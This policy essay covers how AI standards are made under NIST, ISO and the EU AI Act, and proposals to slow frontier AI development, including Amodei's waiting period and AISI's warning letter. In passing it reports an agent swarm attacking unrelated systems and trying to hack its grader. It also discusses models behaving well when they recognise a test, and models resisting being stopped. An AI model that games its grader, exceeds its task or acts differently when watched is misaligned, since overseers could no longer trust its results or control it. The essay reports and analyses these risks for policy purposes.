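Congress told NIST at the start of 2021 to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. NIST asked for evidence that July, published drafts in March and August 2022, and finished in January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The framework was general enough to cover chatbots, but NIST still had to write a supplement on generative AI. It then published two drafts of guidance on the misuse of frontier models, in July 2024 and January 2025.

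ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023. ISO's requirements for the firms that certify companies against it followed in July 2025, 19 months later.

The European standards were slower. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission requested the standards on 22 May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. Officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail, the overall structure, and how the standards fitted together. EN 18286 appeared in July 2026, and the Commission listed it on 14 October, almost 41 months after the request.

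| Document | Start | Finish | Frontier models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | July 2021 | January 2023 | Several, including the model behind ChatGPT |
| NIST's supplement on generative AI | October 2023 | July 2024 | At least seven from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | September 2024 | July 2025 | At least six from the same three companies |
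| EN 18286, on quality management | May 2023 | October 2026 | At least 12 versions of Anthropic's Claude alone |

Counting new models somewhat exaggerates the problem, since a new model does not necessarily make a standard wrong. The high-risk standards mostly concern uses such as hiring and policing, and an unfair hiring system is unfair whichever model it runs on. NIST's framework also remained in use after ChatGPT's release, with a supplement. A document that listed particular tests of hacking skill would have become outdated much faster.

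The standards blogger adamleonsmith attributes the European delay partly to the complexity of the task, the standards organisations' limited resources, and the need for agreement within an unusually large committee. Some parts of the AI Act also had no equivalent in existing international work. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve for quality management because of "foundational differences" between its approach to risk and the Act's. ISO usually defines risk in relation to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act is meant to prevent harm to other people.

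### The Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a week before that date. No supporting standard had been listed in the Official Journal by 2 August. Duties for uses such as hiring now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay to late standards and guidance, and to the late appointment of national authorities.

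The AI Act did not strictly depend on the standards, because a company can comply without them. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate. In its February reply to the ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning to write any, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. A legislature that leaves the details to a committee may therefore have to wait for that committee to finish, unless the legislature is willing to use a substitute.

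The Commission first proposed that the duties start after it confirmed the standards were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. This was an improvement, because a company that benefits from delay would otherwise have had a reason to prolong the drafting.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains that Brussels only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and wanted legislators to change the rules. Even people who support the rules may find the extra time too short. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public comment to the Official Journal. If the bias standard takes as long, companies will have roughly two months to apply it before the duties begin.

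### The EU code of practice

The EU did not postpone its duties for general-purpose models, partly because it had a quicker substitute for standards, a code of practice that national bodies did not have to vote on. Independent experts began drafting the code in September 2024, with comments from nearly a thousand participants. They finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months late but three weeks before the duties took effect.

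The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A signatory can cite the code when explaining how it complies, but the Omnibus's recitals confirm that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity. A company that follows the code therefore gets less legal certainty than one that follows a listed standard.

Much of the code is about process, and some of it is unclear. One commitment requires developers to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, to give those people enough money, staff and computing power, and to promote a healthy attitude to risk. More than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still using a detailed checklist to work out how developers should interpret this commitment. The experts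 had saved time partly by leaving such questions for later. They also let each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas a performance standard would have to specify a number.

*How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Flores Moleón, 2026) warns that the EU's approach lets large technology companies help oversee themselves. This is a real danger with a voluntary code, because its drafters have to keep it acceptable to the companies it covers. Still, the code gave officials something to use in August 2025, when a full set of standards would have been years away.

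### Duties tied to the state of the art

A legislature can require the best current practice instead of naming a method, so that the requirement changes as methods improve. The AI Act does this for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must evaluate them with tools "reflecting the state of the art".

This works only if somebody is improving the methods. If every developer uses weak monitoring, weak monitoring is the state of the art, and nobody gains by being the first to do better. California's carmakers had a similar reason to hold back in the early 1960s.

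Courts have sometimes refused to let an industry set its own standard in this way. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, a tug company lost a claim over barges that sank in a storm. Its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and the judges did not accept the excuse that few other owners supplied them. Radios, however, were cheap and anyone could buy one. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that did not use a good filter that was available, but not to one that lacked a reliable test for hidden misalignment if no such test existed.

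The Omnibus has a better version of the rule in its ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and also demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Because of the second condition, a company cannot defend an ineffective safeguard by showing that its competitors' safeguards are no better. Someone still has to decide what "sufficiently" means, probably after a complaint, so developers get less warning than a published standard would give.

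### NIST's early drafts

NIST publishes drafts long before it settles the text, so developers can start using the advice at once. In 2025 it also began writing "zero drafts", rough versions that it collects comments on and then offers to standards committees as a starting point. This is a sensible way to save time while still letting people object later.

A draft may be changed, withdrawn or never finished, so a court or a purchasing officer will be reluctant to rely on it. NIST's documents are also exposed to political pressure, because a government can direct its own agency more easily than an international committee. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework.

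### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a larger change in their 2023 paper *Regulatory Markets*. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate for a type of accident, and license private companies as regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could change their requirements without waiting for a legislature. The government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that fell short.

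The proposal separates the political question of how much risk to accept from the technical question of how to reduce it. It could also attract specialists whom governments cannot afford. But it has the same conflict of interest as an assurance market, because developers would pay the firms that oversee them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to poor mortgage securities and were paid by the banks that issued them. The problem could be worse in frontier AI, where a private regulator might have only two or three large clients and depend on keeping each of them.

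The government's checks are supposed to prevent this, but they depend on the same measurements that a performance standard would. If officials can count accidents, they can tell a good regulator from a lenient one. They can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, because every regulator has a perfect record until one fails. Regulatory markets are therefore more promising for frequent harms, such as fraud or successful attacks on safeguards, than for loss of control.

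### Whether slow consensus protects the public

A presumption of conformity protects companies that follow a listed standard, so a mistake in the standard can make a dangerous practice lawful. This is a good reason to let many people look for mistakes. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports, for example, that the consumer organisation ANEC took part in the work on EN 18286 from the beginning. The European Commission (2025) also said that rights organisations had been much more active in work on AI standards than on standards for other product-safety laws.

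Critics reply that large companies can pay staff to attend meetings for years and most charities cannot. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. The committee's own group on inclusiveness found through a questionnaire that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both results may be right, because a consultant might describe himself as independent.

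Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Even the Commission lacks this information. In November the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the Commission, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). But she asked for more openness in the process, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

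The EU helps smaller interests take part. It gives four organisations, representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, a total of about €4.2 million a year for standards work on all subjects. The small firms' organisation leads the group that wrote the quality management standard. But the Commission acknowledges that these organisations still struggle with the cost of participating and the length of the process.

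The process therefore favours large companies partly because it is long. Each extra year of meetings gives the public another chance to object, but only if someone can afford to attend. Public comment periods, published drafts and paid consumer experts probably protect people more than a slow process does.

Speeding up standards work can also shut people out. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they kept the public comment stage but allowed a standard to skip the final vote if the comments were favourable overall, with any remaining comments left for the next version. That is a reasonable compromise for a management procedure, which companies can revise later. It is riskier for the bias standard,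 because an unfair system could reject people for jobs before the next version comes out.

*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new law to replace the EU's 2012 rules on standardisation. Requiring experts to declare their employers would be an easy improvement and would not slow the work down.

### AISI's standards for the G20

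Britain is about to try something faster and more ambitious when it takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would use the presidency to seek common global principles and standards for AI. On 30 November he promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami in mid-December. There was no sign of them by the end of that week.

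*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) promised a text for discussion, so AISI does not need to achieve in a fortnight what takes ISO three years. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles. People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and AI should be used for good.

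AISI could write useful standards now for incident reports and independent checks, specifying what a report must contain, how soon a developer must send it, and what access an evaluator needs. Laws in California and the EU already provide examples. A standard for human control would be much harder to write because it would need a test of whether people could stop a capable model that was trying to avoid being stopped. AISI would do better to publish the parts that are ready than to wait for a complete set.

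Getting governments to agree on standards may take longer than drafting them. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 cannot make either country comply, and the US government opposes foreign AI rules that it considers burdensome. It might still accept standards for reporting and testing, particularly if American companies already meet most of them.

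## Slowing development so that safety research can catch up

Public research and standards are meant to make AI safer to use. A government can also give that work time to catch up with what AI can do, by making companies take longer to build more capable models.

Slowing means that models keep improving but developers spend longer on each step, for instance because they must wait before using a new model in their research. Pausing means that developers stop training more capable models, either for a fixed period or until a government lets them resume. A conditional limit allows development to continue until a specified event, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous ability, and then restricts it until the developer meets a safety requirement. Similarly, Anthropic proposed in June that AI laboratories prepare for a coordinated slowdown that would begin if models started building their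 own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*.

Under all three, research and regulation each make the other more valuable. The amount of safety research finished before a dangerous model arrives is roughly its speed multiplied by the time available, so a rule that adds a year is worth about twice as much if research moves twice as fast. Pauses and conditional limits also depend on research directly, because researchers have to supply the test that triggers the limit and the method that would justify lifting it.

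### AISI's letter of 29 November

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, described the gap in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham published it the next day and read two passages to the chairs of the Commons select committees (Liaison Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). In the first, the directors wrote that companies were already using AI to help develop their next models, and that there were signs this was speeding up progress. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go. It might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

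In the second passage they concluded, though again they were "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, potentially causing significant harm.

Reuters quoted a third passage, about safety methods, in a story that The Straits Times ran as *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors wrote that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They stated this without hedging, although they were uncertain how fast AI would improve.

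The same story quotes the letter as saying that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the committee's transcript, Burnham makes this comment himself, between the two passages he reads out, and it is less cautious than those passages.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) explained the possible feedback loop in its *Technical primer*, published on the same day. A stronger model can take over more of the research, which may lead to a still stronger model. If this speeds up progress, developers and governments may have too little time to measure what a model can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. AISI added that progress could also slow down.

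Much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from AI companies. In September Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). "Leading" meant that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was less impressed, saying that models had helped write their successors' code for years and that attempts to have AI train and improve other AI had brought minor gains without big creative leaps.

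Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draws attention to Anthropic's financial interest. METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration appeared, with key evidence redacted, shortly before a public offering in which the company hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion. It is reasonable to suspect a financial motive, because a company that seems close to an intelligence explosion may attract investors. But METR's staff did see the redacted evidence, so their estimate is more credible than a claim by the company alone.

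### Burnham's four principles

Burnham told the committee he wanted to draw "a line in the sand", and set out the four principles behind his proposed Manchester Compact: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, and said he wanted developers to keep their models from bad actors. Britain will not host the G20 leaders' summit until November 2027, and he accepted that the world could not wait that long. If METR's latest trend continues, the length of tasks the best models can handle will grow about tenfold in a year.

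For now, developers can ignore all four principles. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Burnham had "asked" companies to be transparent and responsible and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to pass the cybersecurity bill. That bill does not cover the training of frontier models.

Liam Byrne asked whether the laboratories would go along with the principles, given how much of METR's evidence Anthropic had redacted. In the exchange Byrne published, Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the companies directly and that some people there thought intervention was needed. This is encouraging, but a company can want governments to intervene and still oppose a particular rule once it knows what complying would cost.

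None of the principles mentions the pace of development, but governments would affect it if they applied the principle of human control strictly. If AISI's directors are right about safety methods, nobody can yet promise to notice and stop every serious failure in a much stronger system. A developer that had to meet the principle before training such a system would therefore have to wait. The principle of keeping models from bad actors would be hard to reconcile with releasing open-weight models.

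### The call to "pace the frontier"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the most detailed recent proposals for slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons why he had changed his mind about speed. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was OpenAI's accident with Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, tried to hack the program that graded them, and sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but he gave no calculation for that forecast.

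He proposed three steps, without asking anyone to halt training. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Several heads of state jointly called for international control of frontier models. Brakel (2026), policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, responded on 28 September in *We must pressure AI companies* and asked for more. He repeated a demand by Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, that countries press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. Brakel also wanted governments to refuse to shield companies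 from liability.

Brakel and Türk demand a conditional limit with no end date. It would give researchers as long as they needed, but someone would have to decide which results were good enough. Otherwise companies could declare the work finished after a few papers, or opponents of AI could keep asking for more research.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined some voluntary steps and a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and he describes the voluntary steps as experiments. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises both the law and the voluntary steps.

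| Element | What the law would require | What Anthropic is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use | Publishing risk reports, with redactions |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed firms, which could block release or internal training | Pausing general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve |
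| Embedded evaluators | Outside staff with employee-like access | Hosting six METR staff |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model can help improve later ones | A 14-day wait |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past set thresholds without matching gains in safety | Delaying its next model by at least six weeks |

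The fifth element, a conditional limit, is probably the most important because it makes permission to continue development depend on progress in safety research, whereas a waiting period ends on schedule even if researchers have learned nothing.

### How much time a waiting period buys

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. If AI is six generations away from escaping human control, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, less than three months. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, within the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Even 18 months is less than the 25 months or so that a project like those AISI funds might take from the call for proposals to adoption.

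Even these figures overstate the slowdown, because they assume that capabilities research stops during the wait. The company can continue that research with its previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, researchers in a 90-day wait do what would have taken them 75 days with the new model, so the rule delays them by only 15 days. If the new model would make research five times faster, they do what would have taken 18 days, so the rule delays them by 72.

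The rule therefore has little effect in ordinary times and much more when a feedback loop is accelerating. A 90-day wait allows at most four generations to build on one another in a year, while a 14-day wait allows as many as 26. Anthropic's experiment could help show whether such a wait is practical, but it would barely slow a fast loop.

Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei responds that a leading company that behaves responsibly can lead others to do the same. He says that when recruits tell the firms they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those firms become more interested in it. That may work for practices that barely slow development, but a competitor has much less reason to copy one that would set back its progress by months.

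### Whether companies would use the time for safety

Anthropic's delay gives some early evidence on whether slowing development helps safety research catch up. The company postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and over 100 more are following, according to Parekh. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

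Moving senior people sets a company back in a race, so the delay was more than symbolic. The security figure is less informative without knowing how serious the issues were, and fixing them does not solve alignment. The announcement was also not obviously bad for business. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their initial price the week before, rose by about 8% that morning.

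A company could also use a delay to prepare ideas and computing power for a faster start afterwards. Thresholds that require matching gains in safety would make this less attractive, because the company could resume only once safety had improved enough, however long that took. Public grants would also help by funding outside researchers to work on safety throughout the delay, whether or not the companies do.

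### Checking that companies comply

Embedded evaluators could probably tell whether a company had begun a large training run, but a ban on using a model to improve other models would be harder to enforce. Amodei's version of the ban exempts safety and security work, and there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. For example, an engineer might ask the new model to fix a fault in software that both safety and capabilities teams use. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses the related problem of distinguishing routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement.

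The rule also needs a way to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. A company that decided this itself could release several modest improvements and never trigger the wait. An inspector could prevent that by comparing each model with the best one from a year earlier.

Checks between countries are less developed. Neither China nor the United States is likely to let the other's evaluators work inside its companies. Brakel wants governments to invest in verification built into computer hardware, which could let each side check what the other is doing with its chips. This is a good use of public research money because no company profits much from making an arms-control agreement possible. The research also has to start years before such an agreement.

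### Rivals in other countries

Amodei rejects a full pause mainly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead over China. The extra year or two that he wants would use up all of it, unless China also slowed down or the lead grew.

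He therefore wants tighter controls on exports to China alongside the limits. The two policies conflict somewhat, because China has less reason to agree to a joint limit with a country that is trying to keep it behind. But China could still want a limit for its own safety, and the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

A limit within the United States could also work for a while without China. If four American companies each have a few months' lead over the next, none can safely stop alone, but a law that binds them all would not change their order. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft quickly supported the September plan, but Washington called it a hoax. Some of the coordination Amodei wants would also be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

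### What researchers could learn in the extra time

Amodei thinks the pause that some people called for in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He has a point about experiments, but researchers did not need today's models to work on theory or to study debate with human volunteers. Legislators could also have used a pause.

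If safety research needs strong models, researchers might eventually run short of new things to study during a long pause. The waiting period deals with this fairly well, since safety researchers can use the new model while capabilities researchers wait.

An OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field doubts that slowing development will be enough. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, he argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that people are losing the ability to test how they behave when they believe nobody is watching. A model that recognises a test will behave well during it. He expects developers to train models to score well on measures of alignment, and the scores will rise as they do on every other benchmark. Today's models may already be the most capable ones whose good behaviour is useful evidence of alignment.

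If he is right, developing stronger models more slowly would still produce unreliable reassurance, only at a slower rate. His argument supports a limit on how capable models become, at least until researchers have evidence that does not depend on a model's behaviour. Interpretability or mathematical proofs about training might provide such evidence. Both need time, so a delay could still be useful, but it would be much more useful if the research did not rely on behavioural tests.

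The claim that future tests will reveal almost nothing new is probably too strong, because models still misbehave in tests, and a bad result is informative even when a good one isn't. But AISI and Anthropic already disagree about whether newer models do better in tests because they have improved or because they have learned to recognise a test.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) also thinks the ability to check AI is falling behind. Taylor, who set up the US testing centre and now runs an AI company, wants public, standardised testing tools that include formal reasoning checks. A formal proof stays valid even if the AI that wrote it knew someone would check it. But nobody can yet state most of what people want from an AI system precisely enough to prove that the system does it.

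### The best case against limits

Slowing AI development can lead to deaths that the technology would have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI could prevent a quarter of those deaths, a year's delay would raise the average person's chance of dying by about 0.2 percentage points. Counting only the lives of people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than that. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% should therefore oppose the delay, while someone who puts it at 10% could support it if they believe a year of extra research would remove more than a fiftieth of the risk.

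Some limits would also hold back defenders against cyberattacks. Burnham told MPs that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Attackers will eventually get stronger open-weight models, and hospitals and ministries need better tools before then. Amodei's waiting period would let defenders use a new model, but a pause on training would leave them without one.

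Enforcing a slowdown would also give a government powers it could misuse to favour one company or to get its way on an unrelated issue. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait "substantially", and official testers could block a company's internal training. The White House's request that companies withhold models from AISI shows how readily officials can make access to AI political. Limits could also protect the leading companies, since a challenger that caught up would have to wait just when it might overtake them. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce these dangers but not remove them.

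Finally, sceptics such as Thickstun may be right that AI's contribution to AI research is still fairly ordinary. That would be a strong objection to a long pause, which would give up a great deal to prevent something that was not about to happen. It would be a much weaker objection to a waiting period, because companies would lose little by waiting to use new models that don't add much to the research.
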